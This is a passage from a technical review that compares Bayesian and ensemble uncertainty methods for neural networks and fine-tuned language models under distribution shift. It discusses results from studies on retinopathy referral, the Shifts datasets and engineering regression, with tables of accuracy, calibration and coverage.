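The reason for Bayes by Backprop's high accuracy is less clear. Seligmann and colleagues tested two possible explanations. Weaker weight decay made the single network more accurate on CivilComments, but not as accurate as Bayes by Backprop. Restricting dropout and SWAG to the last layer on Amazon left their accuracy close to the single network's, so confining the uncertainty to that layer does not explain Bayes by Backprop's gain either. IVON, like Bayes by Backprop, fits independent Gaussians to the last layer, but it gained much less. They infer that IVON's natural-gradient training is poorly suited to this type of network.

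The advantage of Bayes by Backprop may partly reflect a weak baseline. Koh and colleagues reported 56.0% on CivilComments and 53.8% on Amazon for ordinary networks, slightly more than Bayes by Backprop achieved here. The single network in this study scored 14 points lower than theirs on CivilComments and 8.5 points lower on Amazon. Bayes by Backprop may therefore have made up for a problem in the training recipe, and a well-tuned classifier might not gain ten points from it.

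Its probabilities were also worse than the single network's on both tasks, despite the higher accuracy. SWAG had the best NLL of these methods on CivilComments, but mainly because it was less confident about everything. Over all comments, it was underconfident by 0.152 and its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 87.7%. In the worst group it was still overconfident by 0.184.

### Referring eye scans to a doctor

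Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, tested uncertainty the way a clinic might use it. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A network decides whether each scan shows a sight-threatening case, and the clinic refers the scans the network is least sure about to a doctor. The tester then scores the network on the remaining scans. Referring scans at random would leave the score unchanged.

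Filos and colleagues trained small networks on 35,126 scans from the EyePACS collection in the United States, then tested them on other EyePACS scans and on scans from India, which came from different patients and equipment. Every method used about 2.5 million parameters, so the variational network had to be narrower than the others. The single network was the dropout network with dropout switched off at test time.

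Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended the test with more methods and a ResNet-50, which is about ten times as large as the earlier network. They built ensembles of three networks for every method. They also added a severity shift, in which training scans show moderate disease at most and test scans show only severe cases.

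The table gives accuracy on the scans that remain after the doctor takes the most uncertain half. "VI" is mean-field variational inference. The 2019 columns come from the first study and the 2022 columns from the second.

| Method | 2019, US | 2019, India | 2022, US | 2022, India | 2022, severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 86.1% | 77.5% | 95.9% | 87.6% | 93.2% |
| VI | 88.1% | 81.1% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
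| MC dropout | 91.3% | 84.1% | 97.4% | 88.1% | 99.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 89.9% | 84.3% | 97.2% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Ensemble of VI | – | – | 95.4% | 93.7% | 87.4% |
| Ensemble of dropout | 92.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 88.0% | 99.4% |

In 2019, the ensemble of dropout networks performed best on both the American and the Indian scans. All the methods had about the same accuracy on the American scans without referral, so the differences after referral reflect how well each method identified its errors. A deep ensemble did slightly worse than dropout on the American scans and about equally well on the Indian ones.

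Filos and colleagues also used their results to criticise the small UCI tabular datasets that Bayesian researchers had relied on. An earlier ranking on those datasets had placed VI well above dropout, but dropout did better on the eye scans. They suspect that researchers had tuned their methods too closely to the simple datasets.

In the 2022 study, the ranking of the methods depended on the shift. Dropout was best on the American scans and far ahead on severe cases. On the Indian scans it did worse than VI, which was among the weaker methods on the American ones. VI had done worse than dropout on the Indian scans in the 2019 study, which used the same pair of countries. The 2022 study used a larger network and different image processing, and its form of VI penalised only the width of each weight's distribution. Changing the network and the training recipe can therefore reorder the methods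 as much as changing the shift can.

Dropout's lead on severe cases is hard to interpret because every scan in that test set shows disease, so a network that called every scan diseased would score 100%. A better measure is the AUC, the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher predicted probability of disease than a healthy one. On the severe and familiar scans combined, the AUC was 92.0% for dropout, 88.9% for the deep ensemble and 86.3% for the single network, so dropout did separate diseased from healthy eyes better. But Band and colleagues say they trained their single network with weight decay only, so dropout may have helped by reducing overfitting during training rather than by averaging predictions at test time.

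### A failure that accuracy did not reveal

The uncertainty estimates were poor on the Indian scans, but this could not be seen from the AUC, the usual measure of diagnostic quality. Band and colleagues found that, without referral, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian scans than on the American ones. Nearly all the methods met the British health service's minimum standard on the Indian scans, although only the dropout networks had met it on the American scans.

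| AUC on the Indian scans | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.2% | 80.1% | 55.4% |
| MC dropout | 94.0% | 87.4% | 65.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2% | 91.2% | 67.4% |
| VI | 91.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Ensemble of VI | 93.2% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

For the first three methods, referring the most uncertain scans lowered the AUC on the rest, so a clinic would have done better to refer scans at random. Referring 70% of scans still raised accuracy, from 86.8% to 88.2% for dropout and from 87.5% to 90.1% for the deep ensemble. On the American scans, the same referral rate had raised dropout's accuracy from 90.9% to 98.1%.

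Most of the networks were more certain about the Indian scans than about the American ones. When Band and colleagues used entropy to tell the two apart, the AUROC was 37.6% for dropout and 41.7% for the deep ensemble, both worse than chance. Variational inference also failed to detect the change of country, with an AUROC of 51.2%, but its uncertainty estimates were still useful for finding its errors.

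The severity shift shows the opposite mismatch, where a good score for detecting unfamiliar inputs does not imply useful referrals. An ensemble of a modified form of VI was best at recognising severe cases as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 79.7%. But it classified only 54.4% of them correctly, and its accuracy was 60.6% even with 70% referred. Dropout was quite certain about severe cases, so its AUROC was 34.9%, but it usually classified them correctly.

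These results apply to networks tuned only on American scans. When Band and colleagues also used a small set of Indian scans for tuning, accuracy and uncertainty estimates on the Indian test scans improved significantly, although the networks never trained on those scans. A clinic that can label a few hundred local scans before adopting a system should probably do so, and should then compare the methods again.

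### Weather, translation and traffic

Natural shift also affects data other than photographs and reviews. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) takes up the case of sleep scoring. Malinin, Band and colleagues, in *Shifts*, published three large datasets from industrial services in 2021:

- Weather: 10 million records. The models train on tropical, dry and mild climates from September to early April and face snowy and polar climates from mid-May to early July.
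- Translation: English to Russian. The models train mainly on news and parliamentary text and face Reddit posts with slang and spelling mistakes.
- Traffic: 600,000 driving scenes. The models predict how vehicles will move, train on dry weather in Moscow, and face Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, sometimes in rain or snow.

The main results compare single models with ensembles and omit most Bayesian methods, so they show whether ensembling helps but not whether it is the best choice. The weather models are also sets of decision trees rather than neural networks. To score the models, Malinin and colleagues replace the least certain predictions with the true answers, as if a perfect expert had taken over, and measure the area under the curve of remaining error, where a smaller area is better.

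| Task | Ensemble size | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 | 2.320 | 1.335 |
| Type of precipitation | 10 | 0.180 | 0.164 |
| Translation | 3 | 34.80 | 34.57 |
| Traffic, simpler model | 5 | 12.91 | 10.57 |
| Traffic, more flexible model | 5 | 14.32 | 15.16 |

The gain was largest for temperature, where the ensemble reduced the squared error by about 14% but the area by 42%, so most of its advantage came from identifying the worst forecasts more reliably. The ensemble made hardly any difference in translation. With the more flexible traffic model, it was worse than a single model on this measure, although it did better when Malinin and colleagues measured error as distance from the true path.

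The best measure of uncertainty depended on the task. For precipitation, mutual information among the ensemble's members separated shifted records from familiar ones with an AUROC of 83.4%, compared with 66.2% for plain confidence, but confidence was slightly better at detecting wrong forecasts. For traffic, the models' uncertainty was barely useful for distinguishing new cities from Moscow, with AUROCs of 51% to 53%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that high uncertainty about vehicles' future movement everywhere masks the effect of an unfamiliar place.

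The Shifts Challenge, a public competition, used the same data. Competition results are harder to use for choosing a method because, as Seligmann and colleagues point out, entrants usually tune and modify their algorithms heavily for the task. An entry may win because of those changes rather than because of how it estimates uncertainty.

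## Results for large pretrained models

Large language models are too expensive to train five or ten times from scratch, as a tester can do with image classifiers. Instead, a developer pretrains a model once on a vast amount of text, and others fine-tune it for their own tasks. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) name two obstacles to ensembling these models. The first is storage: a single copy of LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion weights, takes up 25 GB. The second is that all members start from the same pretrained weights. Seligmann and colleagues suspected this was why their DistilBERT ensembles gained almost nothing on shifted text.

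Most comparisons focus on fine-tuning because that is when the models' predicted probabilities become unreliable. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, note that large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated but often become overconfident when fine-tuned on small datasets.

### Plex

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to test pretrained models on many kinds of reliability at once. Tran and colleagues built one model for images and one for text, with up to 1 billion weights and up to 4 billion pretraining examples. They tested on 40 datasets covering 10 types of task, including calibration, selective prediction, detecting unknown classes, covariate shift and learning from a few examples. Each model had to use its ordinary output for every task, not a specially designed score, because they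 wanted to avoid methods that detect unknown classes well but do worse at everything else.

Plex adds BatchEnsemble to the pretrained networks and, according to Wang and colleagues, applied it during pretraining. In the small networks that Zamyatin and colleagues tested, BatchEnsemble's members made nearly identical predictions.

Plex set new records on many of the datasets, and Tran and colleagues report that results depended on model size and the amount of pretraining data. They cite earlier work in which large-scale pretraining improved calibration under covariate shift and the detection of unknown classes. Their main comparison is with the best specialised model for each task, but those models also differed from Plex in size and pretraining, so the records do not show how much the uncertainty method contributed.

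### Ensembles of adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes ensembles of much larger models affordable. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small addition, the adapter, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{n_{\text{out}} \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n_{\text{in}}}$$

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank r = 8, A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. The adapters for LLaMA-13b take up 30 MB, so an ensemble of five needs about 25.2 GB instead of 125 GB. The ensemble still needs five passes through the whole network for each question.

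B starts at zero, so every member begins as the same model, but Wang and colleagues found that the members became different enough to be useful. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, five adapters usually gave considerably better accuracy and calibration than one, while MC dropout with five samples gave only a marginal gain. On one of these sets, CommonsenseQA, varying either the random values in A or the order of the training data was enough to make an ensemble effective, and the data order contributed more.

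After fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA, an ensemble of adapters had better NLL and ECE than a single adapter on MMLU exam questions, but ensembling did not prevent the loss of pretrained knowledge about the MMLU subjects.

The ensemble remained severely overconfident even on questions similar to those it was trained on. After 20 passes through 411 MMLU questions on science and technology, it answered 41% of the test questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.40 and an NLL of 4.04. Giving all four answers equal probability would produce an NLL of 1.39. Very strong weight decay on the adapter matrix B prevented the steep rise in NLL, and combining it with an ensemble gave the best NLL. When training data is scarce, it is therefore better to regularise the adapters before adding more of them.

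### Laplace and variational adapters

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and fitted a Laplace approximation to its roughly 6 million adapter weights. They tested the model under a small shift, using the ARC science questions, and under a larger shift, using MMLU questions on computer science, engineering, law and health.

*BLoB* (2024) repeats much of this test with a variational method that applies Bayes by Backprop to the matrix A and keeps a single value for each weight in B. Its large shifts are college chemistry and physics. In the table, the far test is computer science for Yang and colleagues and chemistry for *BLoB*.

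| Study | Method | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ECE | NLL | Far test accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Single adapter | 67.9% | 0.222 | 1.30 | 42.0% | 0.342 | 1.90 |
| | MC dropout | 67.7% | 0.214 | 1.24 | 41.9% | 0.337 | 1.86 |
| | Ensemble of three | 69.0% | 0.185 | 1.15 | 41.9% | 0.304 | 1.74 |
| | Laplace, last layer | 68.1% | 0.213 | 1.30 | 45.6% | 0.303 | 1.80 |
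| | Laplace, all adapters | 69.2% | 0.088 | 0.90 | 45.1% | 0.158 | 1.35 |
| *BLoB* | Single adapter | 66.2% | 0.222 | 1.16 | 40.6% | 0.217 | 1.56 |
| | MC dropout | 69.0% | 0.195 | 1.08 | 42.7% | 0.179 | 1.59 |
| | Ensemble of three | 67.3% | 0.076 | 0.86 | 43.8% | 0.120 | 1.28 |
| | Laplace, all adapters | 69.1% | 0.058 | 0.81 | 44.1% | 0.108 | 1.35 |
| | BLoB, ten samples | 67.7% | 0.096 | 0.83 | 44.8% | 0.098 | 1.38 |

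In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Laplace on all adapters had much better ECE and NLL than the ensemble on every shifted set, and similar accuracy on most of them. However, Laplace's NLL was 1.50 on health, 1.58 on engineering and 1.74 on law, all worse than the 1.39 that a uniform guess would get.

The ensemble does far better in *BLoB*, where it has the best NLL on chemistry. Laplace has a slightly better NLL than the ensemble on physics (1.36 against 1.39), and the BLoB method has the best NLL on the easier ARC questions (0.60 against the ensemble's 0.69). Chemistry and physics have only about 100 test questions each, so small differences in ECE there mean little.

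The two ensembles' results are hard to reconcile. Both ensembles used the same base model, training questions and number of adapters, yet their ECE on ARC-Challenge was 0.185 in one study and 0.076 in the other. The lower figure is also surprising because the same ensemble had an ECE of at least 0.13 on the familiar OpenBookQA questions. Details of the training or averaging probably matter (*BLoB* averages logits), and neither study alone is enough to establish whether Laplace beats an ensemble.

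The table also omits temperature scaling, which came close to Laplace on in-distribution questions when Yang and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data to fit the temperature. On OpenBookQA, for example, the NLL was 0.67 with temperature scaling and 0.62 with Laplace.

Some later papers report better scores on these questions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports an NLL of 1.22 on computer science, but its accuracies under shift for the single adapter and dropout are identical to the 2023 figures. It apparently reused the old baselines, so part of its lead may come from a different training run.

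### Newer models and a stronger control

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran nine methods in a shared codebase on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The ensemble had ten adapters, and most of the other averaging methods drew ten samples. Two of the methods, ScalaBL and TFB, are new here. ScalaBL learns a Gaussian over only r numbers per adapter. TFB adds as much random noise to a trained adapter as it can without noticeably worsening its fit to the training data.

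The table shows results for models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on five MMLU subjects (biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics), averaged over the subjects.

| Method | Accuracy, 8 billion | ECE | NLL | Accuracy, 14 billion | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 67.6% | 0.218 | 1.24 | 73.0% | 0.208 | 1.25 |
| Temperature scaling | 67.6% | 0.126 | 0.77 | 73.0% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
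| MC dropout | 67.8% | 0.219 | 1.25 | 73.9% | 0.202 | 1.25 |
| Ensemble of ten | 68.2% | 0.192 | 1.08 | 71.3% | 0.128 | 0.68 |
| Laplace | 66.9% | 0.114 | 0.81 | 73.1% | 0.144 | 0.70 |
| BLoB | 68.3% | 0.149 | 0.89 | 72.8% | 0.171 | 0.89 |
| ScalaBL | 68.6% | 0.141 | 0.80 | 73.7% | 0.128 | 0.70 |
| TFB | 67.7% | 0.168 | 0.99 | 73.4% | 0.152 | 0.90 |

Temperature scaling had the best average NLL at both model sizes, although it needs only one pass per question. At 8 billion weights, it beat the ensemble on ECE and NLL in all five subjects. At 14 billion, the ensemble had better NLL in biology and mathematics but was less accurate than a single adapter in every subject.

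This comparison probably understates how well ensembles perform. Samplawski and colleagues scaled the single adapter but not the ensemble. The ensemble's members also seem to have been weaker than the single adapters in the same table. On a task of identifying which formula produced a plot, the 8-billion-weight model had an NLL of 0.092 with a single adapter and 0.132 with the ensemble. An ensemble's NLL is never worse than the mean NLL of its members, so the members' mean must have been at least 0.132.

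Temperature scaling does well here partly because the single adapters were already overconfident on OpenBookQA, so much of the problem was visible on the validation questions. It fails when the overconfidence appears only after the shift. Samplawski and colleagues trained the smallest model to evaluate logical formulas, then gave it equivalent problems drawn as circuits. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 62.5%. The single adapter's ECE was only 0.031 on the formulas, which left little to correct. On the circuits, its ECE was 0.126 without scaling and 0.123 with it. The ensemble did no better on the circuits, with an ECE of 0.135, while BLoB's was 0.079 and TFB's was 0.033. However, TFB's ECE on the original formulas was 0.069, worse than the single adapter's.

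The circuits may be a more informative test than the move from OpenBookQA to MMLU, which Samplawski and colleagues consider a poor test of shift because the scores depend mainly on what the model learned in pretraining. They also added noise to medical scans and asked an image-and-text model yes-or-no questions about them. Under the heaviest noise, the single adapter stayed confident in its wrong answers. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace were much less confident, but so was the temperature-scaled adapter.

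The amount of training data also affects how much the methods differ. On Winogrande, a set of sentence-completion problems, the 14-billion-weight model trained on 160 examples had an NLL of 2.53 with a single adapter, 1.72 with the ensemble, 0.71 with BLoB and 0.58 with temperature scaling. With 10,234 examples, all four were between 0.29 and 0.33. These test questions were not shifted, and temperature scaling had an unrealistic advantage because its temperature was fitted on a validation set of 30,164 labelled examples. With only 160 labelled examples in total, some would have to be set aside to fit the temperature, whereas BLoB can train on all of them.

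Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace needed far more memory at prediction time than any other method, and that the gap grew with model size. In the earlier study, Yang and colleagues found that Laplace used only 1–5% more memory than ordinary fine-tuning, but they measured memory while training the adapter and fitting the Gaussian.

Their benchmark does not include SWAG or IVON. *BaRA* (2026) notes that an existing version of SWAG for adapters needs additional passes to estimate its statistics. New variants continue to appear. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built one by randomly switching off parts of each adapter.

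### Model size and free text

The largest model in these adapter tests has 14 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from December 2024, has 671 billion, though it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The ranking could well change at that size, because the gap in average NLL between the ensemble and temperature scaling shrank from 40% at 8 billion weights to 5% at 14 billion.

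The answers in these tests are also much simpler than those people usually want from a language model. The model chooses a letter or a word such as "yes", and the tester compares the probabilities of the few permitted choices. In free text, the same answer can be worded in many ways, so a sentence's low probability may reflect the number of possible wordings rather than uncertainty about the fact. Many current models also write out their reasoning before answering, whereas these tests require an immediate answer. Wang and colleagues say that adapter ensembles can be used for open-ended text but tested them only on multiple-choice questions, and *BLoB* lists text generation as future work.

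Samplawski and colleagues report that the most popular approaches to estimating uncertainty in large models use only the output, either by comparing several sampled answers or by asking the model to state its confidence. These approaches also work on commercial models with secret weights, for which nobody outside the company can fit a Laplace approximation or train an ensemble of adapters. The benchmark does not include them, so it cannot show whether averaging over weights is worth the extra effort for users who could use either kind of method.

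## Results for numerical predictions

When a network predicts a number, such as the strength of concrete, the user usually wants an interval around it. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. If the predictive distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the interval is μ ± 1.96σ. Normally, σ combines an estimate of the noise in the data with the disagreement among the sampled networks.

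### Coverage, width and the Winkler score

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. Any method can reach high coverage by giving very wide intervals, so a comparison must also report the average width. The Winkler score charges for both. For an interval from l to u at level 1 − α, and a true value y, it is

$$W = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\, 0)$$

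Lower Winkler scores are better. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so an interval from 20 to 30 scores 10 if the true value is 25, and 10 + 40 × 2 = 90 if it is 32. A wider interval from 15 to 35 scores 20 in both cases. The score is proper for intervals that leave out equal probability at each end.

### Seven engineering datasets

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) is the most direct test of intervals under increasing shift. It compared twelve methods on seven public datasets, with five random seeds for each experiment. The neural networks were small, with two hidden layers, and were trained on at most 3,000 rows.

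The experiment has three steps. In the first, training and test rows come from a random split. In the second, the test rows lean towards one end of a physical variable, such as temperature, but still overlap the training rows. In the third, the hard shift, the test rows lie beyond the training range or come from a different regime:

| Dataset | Prediction | Training data | Hard-shift test data |
|---|---|---|---|
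| Concrete | strength | up to 28 days old | older than 28 days |
| Energy | heating load of a building | up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing |
| Power plant | electrical output | coolest 75% of hours | hottest 25% |
| Yacht | hull resistance | lower speeds | higher speeds |
| Naval | wear in a ship's gas turbine | up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots |
| Turbofan | remaining life of a jet engine | one type of fault | an added second type |
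| Air Quality | carbon monoxide level | before December 2004 | from December 2004 |

The next table gives the mean coverage of nominal 95% intervals at each step. Width and error are fractions of the target's full range. The last column gives each method's average rank across the datasets, based on ranking 11 methods by Winkler score on each one, with 1 as the best. For reference, the table includes a Gaussian process, which predicts from nearby training points, and two methods built from decision trees.

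| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift | Error, hard shift | Mean rank, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 6.0 |
| MC dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 4.9 |
| VI | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 7.0 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 5.7 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 4.4 |
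| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 7.9 |

Without shift, the 95% intervals of the three neural methods have almost the same coverage, all close to 95%. Mild shift lowers their coverage by a few percentage points on average, but in the worst subgroup of each dataset, mean coverage falls to 81% for the ensemble and VI and 85% for dropout. Under hard shift, the intervals of every method in the table miss the true value far more than the nominal 5% of the time.

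Coverage depended more on the kind of hard shift than on the method. On the five datasets where the test rows lay outside the training range, coverage averaged 0.46 over the 11 methods that always give an interval. It averaged 0.81 on Turbofan and Air Quality, where the test inputs overlapped the training inputs but their relation to the target changed. The twelfth method, a form of conformal prediction, can give no interval for an input. It gave none for 85% of the hard-shift inputs on average, and its coverage was between 0.93 and 0.97 on three of the four datasets where it gave any intervals.

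Earlier work on images found a similar collapse. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested ten methods on eight image datasets, including a version of the satellite wealth task from WILDS. In one test, networks trained to count cells in images of 50 to 150 cells were tested on images of 1 to 200. The methods were well calibrated on data without shift, but all ten became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets.

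### What seven datasets can show about ranks

Lawal and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether the methods' mean ranks differed by more than chance. They detected no systematic difference at any of the three shift steps (p = 0.63 under hard shift, 0.23 and 0.24 at the other two).

The test has little power here because it uses only one ranking from each of the seven datasets. The five seeds do not help, since they repeat the experiment on the same data. If the 11 methods were ranked at random on every dataset, a method's mean rank would typically be about 1.2 places from the middle rank of 6, and the mean ranks of two given methods would typically differ by about 1.8. Dropout's lead over the ensemble is only 1.1. The same mean ranks over 16 datasets would have been significant at the 5% level.

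The result in this table therefore gives no basis for choosing between dropout and an ensemble, though it does not establish that the methods are equally good. No method had the best Winkler score on more than two of the seven datasets.

### Why the intervals miss

Under hard shift, the ensemble's intervals were wider than dropout's but contained the true value less often, because its predictions were further off. Lawal and colleagues found that the width of the ensemble's intervals still tracked its errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets. The members disagreed more where the errors were larger, but not enough for the intervals to cover them. Beyond the training data, each member continues roughly along a straight line, and the interval widens only as much as these lines diverge.

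Multiplying all the widths by a constant would keep this useful ordering and raise coverage. Lawal and colleagues did not test this, and the constant could fail under shift in the same way as a fitted temperature.

Gaussian processes achieved higher coverage by producing wider intervals. Far from the training data, a standard Gaussian process returns to a fixed prior guess with a large variance. Its kernel, the function that sets how similar the outputs for two inputs should be, determines how quickly this happens. With the default kernel, the Gaussian process covered every hard-shift point on the Naval data, but its intervals were twice as wide as the target's entire range, too wide to be useful to an engineer.

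The decision trees failed because a tree gives the same prediction and interval for every input beyond its last split. On the Energy data, the quantile forest predicted a heating load of 22.8 at 40% glazing, the value it had learned at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. Its intervals covered only 2% of the points. In the same illustration, which uses one seed, the ensemble continued the trend to 24.5 and the Gaussian process fell back to 21.9.

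Across methods and datasets, the growth in point error had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the loss of coverage. A user who obtains a few true answers after deployment can therefore get some warning of lost coverage by comparing the errors with those on the validation data. But low error does not guarantee good intervals. Under hard shift, NGBoost had the lowest coverage despite having some of the smallest errors.

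### Tuning on the training conditions

Lawal and colleagues tuned every method using only data from the training conditions. For most methods they tried eight settings and kept the one with the best Winkler score on held-out rows. They then asked whether the improvement over the default settings on those rows predicted the improvement on the test set.

| Test data | Rank correlation of validation gain with test gain | Tuned settings beat the defaults |
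|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.33 | 59% of cases |
| Mild shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, tuning was on average no better than leaving the settings alone, but it made large changes to individual results in both directions. Switching the Gaussian process to the kernel that scored best on validation data lowered its coverage on Naval from 1.00 to 0.80 and raised it on Energy from 0.08 to 0.48. Validation rows from inside the training range give no information about how a kernel or a network will behave outside it.

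This weakens any ranking under extrapolation, even one from a fair comparison. With default settings, dropout had the best Winkler score on both Energy and Air Quality. After tuning, the ensemble scored best on Energy and the quantile forest on Air Quality. Lawal and colleagues advise reporting results for several kernels or architectures instead of one tuned configuration. A tester could also hold out the far end of the training range for validation, which would at least resemble extrapolation, although Lawal and colleagues did not try this.

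### Gaps between training regions

A test input can also be unfamiliar when it lies between two groups of training points. The UCI-Gap splits test this by sorting the rows by one input and removing the middle third from the training data. On these splits, Foong and colleagues found the most extreme failures on the Naval and Energy datasets. The results below are for networks with one hidden layer on Naval. NLL can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

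| Method | NLL, random rows | NLL, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | −5.5 | 260 |
| Mean-field VI | −5.8 | 385 |
| Laplace, linearised network | −6.4 | 16 |

The single network had an NLL of 260 in the gap, so its typical error there was more than 20 times its predicted standard deviation, and VI did no better.

Foong and colleagues traced part of the failure to the independent Gaussians of mean-field VI. Take a network with one hidden layer whose input weights are fixed and whose output weights w_i vary independently. The variance of its output is

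$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \mathrm{Var}[b] + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\phi(a_i(x))^2$$

Here b is the output bias, a_i(x) is the input to hidden unit i, and φ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Each squared term is convex in x, meaning that a line segment joining two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The sum of these terms is also convex, so the variance between two inputs never exceeds the larger of the variances at those inputs. If the variance is low at both clusters of data, it must also be low everywhere on the line between them.

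If the weights could be correlated, the curve could vary in the gap and still pass through the data on both sides, because a change in one weight could offset a change in another. Independent weights rule this out. In a small example with the same kind of network, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed higher uncertainty in the gap, so the approximation, not the network, caused the low uncertainty.

Researchers disagree about whether VI and dropout capture the uncertainty between clusters of data in deeper networks. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that both were often more confident between clusters than at them. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) shows a three-layer VI network with clearly higher uncertainty in the gap, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives, but this example proves only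 that a deep network can do this. In *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020), VI and dropout networks with up to three hidden layers still failed to capture this uncertainty on several small synthetic datasets, while deep ensembles became more uncertain in the gaps as depth increased.

Foong and colleagues did not test ensembles, but Seligmann and colleagues ran them on two of the UCI tables. On Energy, the method with the best score on random rows was among the worst in the gaps:

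| Method | NLL, random rows | NLL, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.70 | 7.7 |
| MC dropout | 1.71 | 10.3 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.98 | 64.3 |
| Rank-1 VI | 1.03 | 72.4 |
| IVON | 2.46 | 3.4 |
| Laplace, last layer | 1.65 | 7.0 |
| SWAG | 2.13 | 3.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.24 | 4.4 |
| Ensemble of SWAG | 2.14 | 3.1 |

The ensemble is the only method that did well in both columns. IVON and SWAG scored better in the gaps but worse than a single network on random rows. IVON also uses independent Gaussians, so independence alone need not produce very poor gap scores. However, IVON fitted the data poorly, with a squared error of 6.6 on random rows, against 0.4 for Bayes by Backprop. The gap scores vary so much between splits that the smaller differences mean little. On the second table, house prices, most methods were close together, and Seligmann and colleagues concluded that the benefit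 of ensembles was less clear than on WILDS.

*Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* reports results on nine tabular datasets. Among a single network, dropout, VI and an ensemble of five, the ensemble had the best likelihood in the gaps on four datasets, VI on four and dropout on one. On Naval, the NLL was 4.6 for the ensemble, 15 for VI, 60 for the single network and 524 for dropout. VI avoided the worst of the failure that Foong and colleagues saw on the same dataset, probably because the architecture and tuning differed. On this evidence, an ensemble is the safer choice, mainly because it never failed as badly as dropout did.

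### Dropout against ensembles in three applied studies

Field-specific studies from 2026 have reached opposite conclusions about dropout and ensembles. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained networks to imitate a simulation of a car's bumper beam hitting a barrier. The networks predicted how far a point on the beam moves over time. Their intervals extended two standard deviations either side of the mean, which should cover about 95% of values.

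| Method | Error | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 4.50% | 100% | 13.8 mm |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.89% | 42% | 7.7 mm |

Nine of the ten members had nearly the same error and shared the same bias. Disagreement between members does not measure a mistake they all make, and on two of the test simulations they agreed so closely that the interval covered the true path only 5% or 6% of the time.

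Chavare calls the dropout intervals well calibrated, but their 100% coverage suggests that they were too wide. The study tested only five simulations and one point on the beam, with no deliberate shift. It also used only one dropout model, and results from small regression experiments can vary a lot between runs. The ensemble members did not estimate variance, so the ensemble's interval reflected only their disagreement.

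*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026), which also concerns physics simulation, found the reverse of the crash study, with ensembles achieving better coverage than dropout. Against a target of 90%, dropout's coverage ranged from 18% to 43%, depending on the dropout rate, and ensembles' coverage ranged from 52% with two members to 72% with seven. Raising the dropout rate from 0.05 to 0.20 improved coverage from 25% to 43% but lowered accuracy. The network in the crash study learned its dropout rates during training, so the choice of rate could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

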